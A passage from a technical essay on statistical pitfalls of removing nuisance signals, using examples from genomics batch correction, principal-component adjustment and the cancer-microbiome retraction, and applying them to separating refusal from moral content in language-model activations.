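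Suppose batch 1 contains one sample from group A and five from group B, and batch 2 contains five from A and one from B. There is no real difference between the groups or the batches. Every reading is 0 except that of the A sample in batch 1, which is 1 by chance. The plain difference between the group averages is 1/6. The joint fit compares the groups within each batch, where the differences are 1 and 0, and averages them to 0.5. To match the readings, it must then estimate that batch 2 runs 0.5 lower than batch 1, so the correction raises batch 2 by 0.5 relative to batch 1. The five A samples in batch 2 now read high too, and the later test counts them as independent evidence of a group difference, even though their high values all come from one chance reading.

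Nygaard and colleagues measure the damage with an effective sample size. For a batch with n_A and n_B samples from the two groups, it is

ν = 1 / (1/n_A + 1/n_B)

and the values for separate batches add up. Each batch here contributes 1/(1 + 1/5) = 5/6, for a total of 5/3. A test that ignores the batches assumes six samples per group and uses 1/(1/6 + 1/6) = 3. The F statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, is therefore about 3 ÷ 5/3 = 1.8 times too large. Collecting a hundred times as many samples in the same proportions multiplies both figures by a hundred and leaves the ratio at 1.8.

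The factor of 1.8 is the joint regression's variance factor, 1/(1 − ρ²), for a correlation of ρ = 2/3 between the batch and group labels. The joint regression includes this factor in its margin of error, but the two-step procedure omits it. In large samples, the omission raises a nominal false-positive rate of 5% to about 14%, and one of 0.1% to 1.4%. The relative increase is therefore largest at the strict thresholds required in studies of thousands of genes.

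Nygaard and colleagues took a worked example from the documentation of ComBat, a widely used batch-correction program, and replaced the measurements with random numbers while keeping the batch and group labels. Small p-values were still far too common. They also tried the one-and-five design with 12, 120 and 1,200 samples, adding batch effects to a tenth of 20,000 genes, and found too many small p-values at every sample size.

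They then reanalysed data from a comparison of Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug, with a generic version. There were 34 samples for one drug and 11 for the other, and several batches contained only one of the two. They found 2,011 significant genes when they cleaned the data with ComBat while protecting the treatment labels and then tested as usual, but only 11 significant genes when they included the batch in the test. The original study used different preprocessing and counted two technical replicates of each sample separately, so 2,011 is not its published result.

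A second dataset was much better balanced, with 6 treated and 2 control samples in one batch, 3 and 4 in another, and 9 and 6 in a third. The number of significant results still fell, from 1,003 to 377. This is a less clear warning than the Copaxone result, because the formula above gives an inflation of only about 6% in the F statistic for this design. Most of the fall probably has other causes, such as many genes lying close to the threshold.

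The same mistake is possible with SPLICE and task-conditional LEACE, which protect a target label while removing a nuisance. Suppose a model refuses five-sixths of the morally wrong prompts and one-sixth of the others, and an analyst subtracts refusal's estimated effect while protecting the moral label. A later test that ignores refusal will overstate its F statistic by a factor of 1.8, whether there are 12 prompts or 1,200. If the refusal rates are 95% and 5%, the factor is 5.3, and a nominal 5% test will give a false positive about 39% of the time.

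Leaving the target label out of the correction can also create a false difference when there are more than two groups. Suppose a model refuses 50 cruel, 40 deceptive and 10 neutral requests, and answers 10 deceptive and 40 neutral ones. On some direction, each cruel request scores 4 and all the others score 0. The refused requests then average 2 and the answered ones 0. Subtracting these averages from the corresponding requests moves the deceptive requests to −1.6 on average and the neutral ones to −0.4, although both kinds scored 0 before the correction. Nygaard and colleagues produced the same kind of false difference in simulated gene data by centring each batch.

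### Components that contain the target

Nygaard and colleagues assume that the batch is recorded. When the nuisance is unrecorded, analysts often estimate it from the principal components of the data under study and include those components in the regression. The target also influences these data, so the components can capture part of its effect. *Adjusting for Principal Components of Molecular Phenotypes Induces Replicating False Positives* (Dahl, Guillemot and colleagues, 2019) shows that adjusting for such components can make a genetic variant appear to affect genes it does not affect.

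In a preprint of that work, Dahl and colleagues (2017) derive the error by asking how a small change to a dataset changes its first component. Let Y be a gene-activity matrix with a row for every person, and let g hold each person's value for a variant unrelated to anything in Y. The variant raises gene q by a for every unit of g, so the observed matrix is

Y′ = Y + a·g·e_qᵀ

where e_q is 1 for gene q and 0 for every other gene. The people's scores on the first component form a vector u₁. It is the leading eigenvector of YYᵀ, which means that multiplying it by this matrix changes its length but not its direction. Adding the variant's effect changes the matrix by a small amount E, and the eigenvector turns slightly towards the others:

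u₁′ ≈ u₁ + Σ_{j>1} [u₁ᵀE u_j / (d₁² − d_j²)] u_j

Here d_j² is the eigenvalue belonging to u_j. Because E contains g, the new scores contain a trace of the variant. If the analyst holds these scores fixed and tests an unaffected gene p, the estimated effect is wrong by about

bias ≈ −a·V_p1·V_q1

where V_p1 and V_q1 are the loadings of the two genes on the first component, meaning how much each contributes to it. The minus sign has a simple explanation. Among people with the same component score, carriers of the variant have more activity in gene q, so their other genes must be less active to give the same total.

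Suppose five genes load equally on the component, at 0.447 each, and the variant raises only the first gene, by 1 unit. The bias for each of the other four is −1 × 0.447 × 0.447 = −0.2. The adjusted analysis gives effects of about (0.8, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2), one real and four false. Projecting the component out of the true effect vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives the same result, because the projection removes the overlap by subtracting 0.2 from the effect on every gene in the component, including the four that the variant doesn't affect.

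The bias is tiny when a variant affects one gene among thousands. If 13,120 genes loaded equally on a component, each false effect would be less than a ten-thousandth of the real one. The bias becomes serious when the variant affects many genes. Dahl and colleagues simulated variants that explained 30% of the variation in 5% of genes, using real activity data from 375 people as the background. Adjusting for components computed without reference to the variant greatly inflated the false-positive rate and reduced the power to detect real effects.

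In the published version, Dahl and colleagues also let the trait under study correlate with the confounder. When the two shared about 10% of their variance, all the standard two-step methods produced false positives at more than ten times the intended rate. Two evenly split yes-or-no labels share about 10% of their variance if they agree on 66% of examples, as when half the prompts are morally wrong and a model refuses 66% of those and 34% of the others.

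Larger samples and replication don't reveal these errors. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the bias stays the same, so more of the false effects become significant. The bias depends on the variant's real effect and on how genes load on the component. The real effect is biological and doesn't change between datasets, and the loadings are similar in any dataset with similar confounders. A replication study therefore tends to find false effects with the same signs, which is the usual criterion for a successful replication.

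Dahl and colleagues (2017) show that regressing out the target before computing the components also fails, but for a different reason. The new components are uncorrelated with the target label, so including them doesn't change the label's estimated effect or remove any chance contamination from it. But they explain some of the remaining variation, which makes the estimate look more precise. If they explain 75% of a gene's variance, the t statistic roughly doubles. In these simulations, surrogate variable analysis largely avoided both problems when the researchers specified the target, a genetic variant, in the model. However, they had drawn the variants independently of the confounders, which is a much easier case than separating refusal from moral content.

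Many studies choose the number of components that maximises the count of significant findings. Dahl and colleagues found that the false-positive rate also changes with the number of components, so this rule can favour false findings. Removing whatever number of refusal dimensions gives the strongest value signal carries the same risk.

For activations, the change in direction matters more than the false positive rate per gene, because researchers seldom test coordinates one at a time. Taking components from neutral text, as Sofroniew and colleagues do, helps because a target absent from the text cannot shift them towards itself. But if a component already overlaps with the target, removing that component still alters the extracted direction. The altered direction would probably replicate on new prompts, because the same model would have the same overlap.

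### How a tilted estimate creates an "anti-refusal" signal

The five-gene calculation has a two-dimensional version for refusal. As in the eight-prompt example, let the true refusal direction be (1, 0) and the true target direction, moral wrongness, be (0, 1). Suppose the analyst estimates refusal from prompts in which refused requests are also more often wrong, and obtains n = (2, 0.8). Projecting n out of the target gives

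(0, 1) − (0.8/4.64)·(2, 0.8) = (−0.34, 0.86)

This vector has a cosine of 0.93 with the true target, but its cosine with the true refusal direction is −0.37, where the original target's was 0. The projection has added an "anti-refusal" component. If refusal is ten times as strong as the target, a refusal lowers the score on the cleaned direction by 3.7 units, while moral wrongness raises it by only 0.93. Answered prompts would then tend to score as more immoral than refused ones, and an analyst might conclude that the model complies because it fails to condemn the prompts it answers.

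The size of the invented component depends on how far the refusal estimate leans towards the target. For unit vectors, the dot product of the cleaned target with refusal, before rescaling, is

−(cosine of n with the target) × (cosine of n with refusal)

Random error in n is usually harmless in a space with thousands of dimensions, since little of it points towards any given target. Systematic error is more dangerous. In the earlier example with separate harm and refusal directions, the harmful-versus-harmless contrast had a cosine of only 0.6 with refusal because it pointed mostly along the harm direction. Projecting this contrast out of the true harm direction would leave a vector whose cosine with refusal is −0.8.

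The usual check for leftover refusal can miss this entirely. If n is the difference in means between refused and answered prompts, the refused prompts average 2 more units of refusal and 0.8 more units of moral wrongness. On the cleaned direction, the refusal difference contributes −0.37 × 2 = −0.74 and the wrongness difference contributes 0.93 × 0.8 = 0.74, so the two groups have equal average scores and refusal seems to be gone. But among equally wrong prompts, a refused one still scores 0.74 lower than an answered one. He et al. saw this happen when they regressed the tube label out of their chest X-rays.

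A correction can even reverse the sign of the target feature when the nuisance and target directions are estimated from different datasets. Suppose an analyst estimates the refusal direction by contrasting blatantly harmful prompts with harmless ones. If refusal adds 3 units to an activation and blatant harm adds 4, the estimate is (3, 4) in refusal and harm coordinates. The analyst then looks for harm in subtle moral dilemmas, where it adds only 0.5 units and the refusal rates of the two groups differ by 0.2. The estimated harm direction is (0.6, 0.5). Projecting out the refusal estimate leaves (0.14, −0.11), which points towards refusal and away from harm, whereas the uncorrected estimate was contaminated by refusal but still pointed towards harm.

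Language-model researchers have studied a similar problem. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe for an unwanted concept may use features of the main task even when the concept's own features give perfect accuracy. Their proof covers classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Suppose the first coordinate is the concept and the second is the task, with positive examples at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and negative examples at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that reads only the concept has a margin of 1. A probe along (1, 1) is just as accurate and has a margin of 1.41, so training favours the probe that also uses the task feature.

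Removing the tilted direction mixes the concept with the task. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a fair classifier of people's professions that starts to depend on gender after one round of iterative nullspace projection. In their experiments on synthetic data and several language tasks, the method made classifiers that had not used the concept either start using it or become less accurate. LEACE, which appeared a year later, does not rely on repeated probes, but a difference in means can still tilt when the groups are unbalanced.

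Removal works as intended when the estimate is accurate, as in the topic experiment from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. The same paper tests an alternative that needs no topic labels. It finds directions along which the target class varies more than the other classes do, and keeps only the part of the target estimate along them. This lowered the target estimate's cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and recovered most of the lost performance. However, the method requires treating refusal as variation shared with other classes, which may not hold if refusal is concentrated in the target class.

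### Components that join unrelated features

Even when the first component is a clean measure of the nuisance, later ones may not be. Grinde, Browning and colleagues (2024), in *Adjusting for principal components can induce collider bias in genome-wide association studies*, examined three samples of African Americans, whose proportions of African and European ancestry vary from person to person. In each sample, the first component had a correlation of at least 0.993 with the estimated proportion of African ancestry, while later components had almost none. Many of the later components reflected small regions of the genome in which people inherit long runs of variants together. PCA counts each variant separately, so a single region can look like a major source of variation.

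A single later component often combined regions on several chromosomes. To see whether this mattered, Grinde and colleagues used real genotypes from 8,064 women and simulated a trait that depended on one variant on chromosome 4. With no adjustment, ancestry produced significant associations on every chromosome. Adjusting for the first component left only the true association. Adjusting for the first four brought back a false association on chromosome 6.

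The component had become a collider. Suppose it is the sum of two unrelated variants, z = g₁ + g₂, and the trait y equals g₁. The second variant has no effect on the trait, but y = z − g₂, so regressing y on z and g₂ gives g₂ an effect of −1. For a given z, a larger g₂ means a smaller g₁.

Grinde and colleagues prevented the false signal by thinning out correlated variants before running PCA, which kept about 50,000 of 551,000. Excluding regions already known to cause trouble did not prevent it, and in another sample even strict thinning left later components that followed local regions. The simulated effect on chromosome 4 was larger than is typical for complex traits, so the problem would usually be smaller in a real study. The standard diagnostic, which looks for inflated test statistics across the whole genome, was not sensitive to the problem. In a European American sample, later components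 tended to follow one region each, which leaves no second region where a false signal could appear.

*Novel genetic matching methods for handling population stratification in genome-wide association studies* describes a possible case in real Alzheimer's disease data. The first component had a correlation of 0.80 with one variant and almost none with the disease. Adding that component to the regression lowered the variant's p-value from 6.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷. The paper suggests that an accidental correlation had boosted a false positive, and a large combined analysis by other researchers found no convincing support for the variant.

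In activations, the counterpart of a local region might be a topic, a format or a single source of prompts. Suppose a component of neutral text combines medical subject matter with expressions of distress, because the two often occur together there. With distress as the first coordinate and medicine as the second, the component is (0.71, 0.71). Projecting it out of a pure distress direction, (1, 0), leaves (0.5, −0.5). Half of the squared length of the "cleaned" direction now comes from its negative medical coordinate, which represents an absence of medical content. This is an inference, but a rule that selects enough components to explain half of the variance could easily include such mixtures. Grinde and colleagues recommend plotting how strongly each variant contributes to a component. Because the axes of activation space are arbitrary, it would be better to check which topics and datasets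 score highest and lowest on the component.

### Refusal as a common effect of harm and persona

Refusal can be the collider. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats harm features as upstream of refusal features, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* shows that a compliant persona reduces refusal. If harm perception and persona both affect refusal, holding refusal fixed can create a correlation between them.

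Medical studies face this problem whenever they include only patients. *A robust method for collider bias correction in conditional genome-wide association studies* (Mahmoud, Dudbridge and colleagues, 2022) discusses G6PD deficiency, an enzyme deficiency that appears to protect people with severe malarial anaemia against cerebral malaria. A possible explanation is that people whose anaemia is due largely to the deficiency have fewer of the other risk factors for anaemia, and that those factors also affect cerebral malaria. Similarly, a refusal due largely to a cautious persona requires less perceived harm.

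The table shows an invented set of 400 prompts, with 100 for each combination of harm and persona.

| Model's state | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives harm, cautious persona | 90 | 10 |
| Perceives harm, compliant persona | 36 | 64 |
| Perceives no harm, cautious persona | 10 | 90 |
| Perceives no harm, compliant persona | 4 | 96 |

Harm and persona are unrelated across all 400 prompts, but among the answered prompts their correlation is −0.32, counting caution as positive. Only 14% of the answered prompts with perceived harm involve the cautious persona, compared with 48% of those without. If the two signals are equally strong, a harm direction estimated from answered prompts will have a cosine of −0.33 with caution. An analyst might then report that the model becomes less cautious when it perceives harm, which is false by construction. Including refusal as a covariate instead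 still leaves a gap of 28 percentage points, compared with 35 among the answered prompts.

Harm and persona remain uncorrelated among the refused prompts because the compliant persona multiplies the refusal rate by 0.4 whether or not the model perceives harm. Mahmoud and colleagues note that there is no collider bias when causes combine in this way, but this applies only to the group in which the event (here, refusal) occurred. Most researchers use answered prompts, where the bias can still arise. With other refusal rates, both groups could be affected.

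Selecting on refusal is common. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examine audits of social bias that discard refusals before scoring the replies. They gave three models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. Only Llama 3.1 8B refused any. On questions about what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, leaving only 2 replies about North Koreans to compare with 27 about Americans.

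The other dataset contained questions about how the models would feel about social situations, and there the selection distorted a comparison. Among the remaining replies, 28 of 160 about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans. Llama wrote 25 of these 36 disclaimers, but when it answered, it used them at similar rates for Americans (18 of 40) and North Koreans (7 of 17). Part of the overall gap therefore arose because the filter had removed most of Llama's replies about North Koreans. Selection does not explain the whole gap, because the other two models never refused and still used disclaimers more often for Americans (10 of 120) than for North Koreans (1 of 120).

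The experiment also shows that refusal labels can be fragile. On the questions about action, an early version of the filter missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe. Missing them reduced the ratio between the two refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15. Keeping the refusals and scoring them did not solve the problem, since one dictionary of offensive terms then showed a larger disparity only because it matched the word "can" in "I can't". Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside the bias scores of the completed replies.

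Projecting out the true refusal direction removes the refusal component without changing harm or persona, so it avoids the collider problem as long as the analyst keeps both refused and answered prompts. Regressing out the refusal label or projecting out a difference in means lacks this advantage, because either method can also remove differences in harm and persona between refused and answered prompts. A refusal estimate that holds the request and persona constant, such as one from paired replies, is therefore a better choice for avoiding colliders.

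If selection is unavoidable, another approach is to measure the bias it creates. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for genetic effects on insulin after adjustment for body mass index (BMI). They look for variants that affect only BMI. Any apparent effect of these variants on insulin must come from the adjustment, so they use it to estimate a correction for every variant. Of the variants examined, one in the gene FTO had the strongest association with BMI. It had no apparent association with insulin before the correction (p = 0.87) but a clear association afterward (p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰). The result depends on the assumption that variants affecting only BMI explain more of its variation than any other class of variants does.

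The corresponding control for refusal would be a property that makes a model decline but is unrelated to its values, such as a missing detail in the request. If that property appears related to moral judgement only after adjustment for refusal, the adjustment has probably created the relationship.

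## Leakage and residual nuisance: what the correction lets in and leaves behind

A correction can fail in two ways that accuracy figures tend to hide. Leakage occurs when information about the evaluation data or its labels enters the correction, which inflates later test results. Residual nuisance is nuisance information that remains after the correction, so a supposed value direction may still partly track refusal. Fitting the correction on separate data prevents leakage but does not remove residual nuisance.

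### The cancer-microbiome case

The best-known dispute over leakage in genomics began with a study of microbes in tumours. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) looked for microbial genetic material in 18,116 sequenced samples from patients with 33 types of cancer. They used a procedure called Voom-SNM to correct for differences between sequencing centres, then trained classifiers on the corrected data. Most of the classifiers were 95–100% accurate, and the researchers proposed a blood test for cancer.

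*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) showed that most of the supposed microbial material was human. The reference database left out the human genome but included draft bacterial genomes that contained mislabelled human DNA. In bladder cancer samples, the original data had an average of 560,000 sequence fragments from *Streptococcus*, and the reanalysis found 36. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* recounted 5,734 samples and also found that the original counts were often more than 1,000 times too high.

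The normalisation had a separate problem. All 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer, had a raw count of zero for *Hepandensovirus*, a shrimp virus. After normalisation, 71 of them had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the more than 17,000 other samples had a value that low, so a classifier could identify this cancer using a virus that had not been detected in it. Gihawi and colleagues then selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero, and trained classifiers on the normalised values. These classifiers had a median sensitivity of 0.94 and a median specificity of 0.90, and for 14 of 32 cancers they did at least as well as the original classifiers.

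Gihawi and colleagues concluded that the normalisation had added information about cancer type to the data, but they could not say at which step. The original team, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024) that cancer type was never an input to the normalisation. They also showed that within single sequencing centres, raw and corrected data predicted cancer type equally well.

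Information about cancer type could still have entered the corrected data through the centres. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, point out that ten cancer types came exclusively from one centre, while another centre handled only four types. Suppose a correction lowers every value from one centre by 0.1. A microbe with a value of 0 everywhere now has a value of −0.1 at that centre, which narrows a sample's possible cancer types to those processed there. The within-centre comparison can't detect this, because the shift is the same for every sample at a centre.

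Austin and Korem (2025), who had both co-written the original team's reply, offer an innocent explanation in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*. They used a standard transformation that processes each sample separately, without using labels. It adds a tiny number, here 10⁻⁶, to every microbe's share of the sample, divides by the geometric mean G of all the shares, and takes the logarithm. An absent microbe therefore gets the value log(10⁻⁶/G). In their simulation, the median G was 0.018 in one group and 0.0009 in the other, which gives values of −9.8 and −6.8. The absent microbe separates the groups perfectly because its value reflects the rest of the sample.

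This transformation reproduced three of the four suspicious patterns that Austin and Korem re-examined, although one of the microbes involved already differed between cancers in the raw data. They say they have not shown that leakage was absent. Their explanation also doesn't account for the shared value in 71 carcinoma samples, since samples with different compositions should get different values. A shift by sequencing centre doesn't fully account for the shared value either, because such a shift should have affected the centre's other cancers in the same way.

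The evidence for leakage is stronger where classifiers separated tumours from normal tissue. The blogger gtonkinhill, in *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, reports that the normalisation used sample type, such as "primary tumour" or "solid normal tissue", as the biological variable it preserved, and sample type is the target label in this comparison. The one pattern that Austin and Korem could not reproduce also came from comparing tumours with normal tissue, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. An analyst who removes refusal while preserving a moral label risks the same leak if they split off the test prompts only afterwards.

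*Nature* retracted the paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. In the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), the editors cite a review that found some conclusions "no longer supported". They do not specify whether the counts or the normalisation was to blame, so the retraction does not settle the dispute over leakage. The retraction also affected later research. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew a study that had used the same data, after an updated analysis failed to reproduce their results.

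### Why cross-validation can miss the problem

Cross-validation splits a dataset into parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others. It estimates performance on new data only if the new data resemble the old. Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, measured how a batch effect that correlates with the labels biases this estimate. They took real gene-expression data, assigned samples to two groups at random, and added an artificial batch effect. No gene truly differed between the groups, so the true error rate was 50%.

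On independent data without the batch effect, the error rate was about 50%. Cross-validation gave nearly the same figure when each group was spread evenly over the two batches. As the overlap between group and batch grew, cross-validation increasingly underestimated the error rate, and it gave 0% when each group had its own batch. The classifiers had learned to tell the batches apart, which works as well in the test part as in the training part.

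Soneson and colleagues then removed the batch effect with ComBat before cross-validation, setting it to preserve differences between the groups. With intermediate or strong confounding, the performance estimates were still too optimistic because ComBat had preserved the part of the batch effect that correlated with the groups. When confounding was low and some genes truly differed between the groups, the correction improved the classifiers and left negligible bias in the estimates.

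With one batch per group, ComBat could not preserve the group difference, and cross-validation often gave error rates far above 50% because the correction had made the two groups' averages equal across the whole dataset. Suppose each group has ten samples that average 0 on some gene after the correction. If nine samples from group 1 average 0.1, the tenth must be −0.9. A classifier trained on the nine will learn that group 1 has slightly higher values, and will misclassify the tenth. The same should happen if an analyst equalises the averages of refused and answered prompts across a whole dataset in which every morally wrong prompt is refused. Accuracy well below chance is a warning that someone fitted the correction before splitting the data.

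Fitting the correction separately in each training part would stop this leak, but it would not remove the optimism caused by confounding. Removing that optimism requires test data in which the nuisance and the target are related differently than in the training data. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* reports a hospital effect that the researchers could not correct without making their classifiers less accurate. They then tested two classifiers on 37 patients and 36 controls from a later study at one centre. The AUROCs were 0.55 and 0.54, and both intervals included chance.

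### Frozen surrogate variable analysis

Surrogate variable analysis needs the target label of every sample, and a clinic that tests one new patient at a time doesn't have it. Parker, Corrada Bravo and Leek (2018), in *Removing batch effects for prediction problems with frozen surrogate variable analysis*, adapted the method to this situation:

1. Run surrogate variable analysis on the training samples, and keep each gene's weight and the coefficients that describe how it responds to the hidden artefacts.
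2. Subtract the estimated artefacts from the training data and train a classifier on the result.
3. Append a new sample to the training data and repeat the weighted decomposition with the old weights. This estimates the new sample's artefact values without using its label.
4. Multiply those values by the old coefficients, subtract the result from the new sample and classify it.

The weights and coefficients stay frozen, but the decomposition in the third step runs again for every new sample. A faster version freezes that as well. It stores a matrix P that estimates the artefact values directly, so the correction becomes

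h′ = h − Γ(Ph)

where h is the new sample and Γ contains the frozen coefficients. With one artefact, this has the same form as LEACE. For 100 training samples, 100 new ones and 10,000 genes, the fast version took 1.3 seconds and the exact version 133.9. The exact version was usually somewhat more accurate.

Parker and colleagues tested the exact version on nine gene-expression studies, which they repeatedly split in half at random. Accuracy rose significantly in five, by 0.01 to 0.07. The largest gain was from 0.61 to 0.69 (0.07 before rounding). The other four studies showed one gain of 0.01 and three losses of 0.02, none clearly different from zero. These benefits are modest, and because both halves came from the same study, the training data probably included the same artefacts as the test data. In simulations, the benefits faded when the correlation between batch and target exceeded 0.85.

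A frozen correction can also fail when new data contain a nuisance absent from the training data, such as a model's refusals in a language the analyst never sampled. *Processing-bias correction with DEBIAS-M improves cross-study generalization of microbiome-based prediction models* describes a compromise, which is to train the correction and the predictive model on the training data, freeze the model, and then estimate correction factors for the new data without using their labels. The paper also reports that letting a correction use the test labels "drastically inflates predictive performance".

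### What to fit inside the training fold

For activations, the analyst should set the test prompts aside first and estimate every part of the correction from the training prompts.

| Part of the correction | What can go wrong if test prompts contribute |
|---|---|
| Mean and scale of each coordinate | A prompt's score depends on which other prompts are in the test set |
| Whitening matrix | The nuisance readout fits chance correlations among the test prompts |
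| Nuisance subspace | Refusal looks more thoroughly removed than it will be on new prompts |
| Number of dimensions removed | The analyst picks the number that happens to suit the test set |
| Layer and token position | The best of many chance results looks like a finding |

*Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* discusses the problem in the first row, which arises whenever a normalisation combines information from several samples. The choices in the last two rows are easy to overlook because they don't look like fitting. Suppose an analyst tries all 640 combinations of 32 layers, 5 token positions and 4 choices for the number of dimensions on 100 test prompts that contain no signal. Each accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points around 50%. If the results were independent, the best accuracy would be about 66%. Neighbouring layers give similar results,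 so the real inflation would be smaller, but it could still be mistaken for evidence of a weak value direction.

Nested cross-validation, which Soneson and colleagues used for their classifiers, avoids this. An inner round within the training prompts selects the layer, position and number of dimensions. An outer round then tests the whole procedure on prompts not used in that selection.

SPLICE needs particular care because it uses the target labels to build its projection. With more coordinates than prompts, a short calculation shows how it can leak them. Let z be 1 for refused prompts and −1 for answered ones, let y be 1 for morally wrong prompts and −1 for the others, and suppose both labels are evenly split. Let ρ be their correlation and n half the difference in means between refused and answered prompts. SPLICE makes the smallest change that removes the covariance with z and preserves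 the covariance with y. For every prompt used in the fit, this gives

h′ = h − n(z − ρy)/(1 − ρ²)

The formula contains y, so SPLICE adds a multiple of each prompt's moral label to its activation. Suppose the original activations encode only refusal, so that h = zn apart from a little noise. If ρ = 0.5, then h′ = n(2y − z)/3. Morally wrong prompts end up at n/3 if the model refused them and at n if it answered, while the other prompts end up at −n if refused and −n/3 if answered. The sign of the coefficient on n now gives the moral label of every prompt, whereas refusal alone predicted it with 75% accuracy.

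An analyst who fits SPLICE to all the prompts before splitting them into training and test sets could report nearly perfect accuracy on a signal that doesn't exist. Fitting it on the training prompts alone keeps the test labels out of the fit, although a probe may still learn the false signal in the training prompts and do badly on the test set. Holstege and colleagues tuned their classifiers' penalty on validation data and scored them on a separate test set. LEACE doesn't use the moral labels, so it cannot leak them in this way.

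### Splitting by template instead of by prompt

Fitting every step only on the training fold does not prevent leakage if the test prompts are near-copies of the training prompts. The same problem arises in medical research when one patient supplies several samples, and *Current research status of risk assessment models for oral squamous cell carcinoma* recommends splitting by patient instead of by sample. *ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects* warns that accuracy can also look too high when scans from the same site appear in both the training and test sets.

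Prompt templates present the same risk. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts made from 20 templates, and each template produces only morally wrong prompts or only harmless ones. If the analyst assigns prompts to the test set at random, nearly every template will appear in both the training and test sets. A probe that detects only the template will then score close to 100% without any information about morality. If the analyst holds out whole templates, that probe will score near chance. The dataset effectively contains 20 independent examples, so collecting more prompts from the same templates helps very little. Topics and source datasets should also be held out whole if they correlate with the label.

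*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the effect can be in data that closely resemble activations. The researchers passed brain scans through two pretrained transformers, BrainLM and SwiFT, and studied the resulting vectors for each person. At two sites that scanned children with and without attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), classifiers based on SwiFT vectors diagnosed ADHD with 77% and 72% accuracy. Always answering "healthy" would score about 72% and 73%, so there was little sign of a real diagnostic signal. When the researchers took all the healthy children from one site and all the patients from the other, accuracy rose to 100%, regardless of which site supplied the patients.

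### What linear erasure leaves behind

Even a correction without leakage can leave the nuisance in a form that linear methods can't detect. Linear erasure makes the average activations of refused and answered prompts equal, but the two groups can still differ in other ways. For example, half the refused prompts might be at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), with the answered prompts split evenly between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so logistic regression gives both coordinates zero weight. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for every refused prompt and −1 for every answered one, so a nonlinear classifier can separate the groups perfectly.

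Tao and colleagues observed this kind of residue after applying ComBat, which adjusts the mean and variance of each coordinate but not the correlations between coordinates. Using ADHD data from nine sites, they tried to identify each vector's site before and after the correction.

| Vectors from | Linear classifiers, before | Linear classifiers, after | Nonlinear classifier, before | Nonlinear classifier, after |
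|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainLM | 94% | 27–29% | 90% | 64% |
| SwiFT | 89% | 25–31% | 85% | 52% |

After the correction, the linear classifiers were about as accurate as always guessing the largest site, which supplied 28% of the scans. The nonlinear classifier still identified the right site more than half the time, so someone who checked only the linear classifiers would have wrongly concluded that the site information was gone.

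Tao and colleagues describe the prediction of diagnosis as essentially unaffected by the correction, which is true for BrainLM but not for SwiFT. The accuracy of linear classifiers on SwiFT vectors fell from 70–71% to 60–61%, below the 64% they would get by always guessing "healthy". Some of the apparent diagnostic signal may have been site information, since two of the nine sites had no patients, but ComBat may also have removed some real signal. The same ambiguity affects a test in which the researchers predicted how strongly activity in different brain networks was correlated. In that test, the share of variance explained by BrainLM vectors fell from 0.179 to 0.004.

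He et al. could likewise still detect the chest tube in their X-rays after applying LEACE. Such residue cannot shift the difference in mean score between refused and answered prompts along any direction, at least in the data used for the fit, but it can distort the results of clustering, sparse autoencoders and nonlinear probes.

Nuisance information left after erasure can also mislead a linear detector that flags prompts above a threshold. Suppose that after erasure the scores average 0 for both refused and answered prompts, but the standard deviation is 2 for refused prompts and 1 for answered ones. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 2 flags 16% of the refused prompts and 2% of the answered ones, so the detector still responds to refusal.

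### How later layers restore a removed signal

Later layers can turn the nonlinear traces of a removed feature back into a linear direction. Many networks contain ReLU units, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the four-point example, one unit can compute max(0, h₁ + h₂) and another max(0, −h₁ − h₂). Their outputs add up to 2 for every refused prompt and 0 for every answered one. If the next layer writes this sum into the residual stream, refusal becomes linearly readable again one layer after it was removed.

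The signal can also return from other tokens. If an analyst removes refusal only at the decision token, later layers can still copy information about harm from the request and compute refusal again. Belrose and colleagues' concept scrubbing edits every layer for this reason. With stored activations, a correction fitted at one layer does not remove refusal from another, so the analyst has to estimate and remove it separately at each layer under study.

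Testing for what remains after the correction is difficult because a probe can appear to detect refusal when no refusal signal is present. The eight-prompt example and the proof by Kumar and colleagues both showed that a probe for refusal may be using the moral signal instead.

To rule this out, the analyst has to hold the moral label fixed. In the example, projecting out the true refusal direction makes all the morally wrong prompts identical, so no classifier can find refusal among them. With real activations, the analyst can train linear and nonlinear classifiers to predict refusal within each moral class, then test them on templates excluded from both the training data and the correction. If the classifiers succeed, refusal is still present, or something closely tied to it is, such as the severity of the request.

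## Checking that a direction found after removal is real

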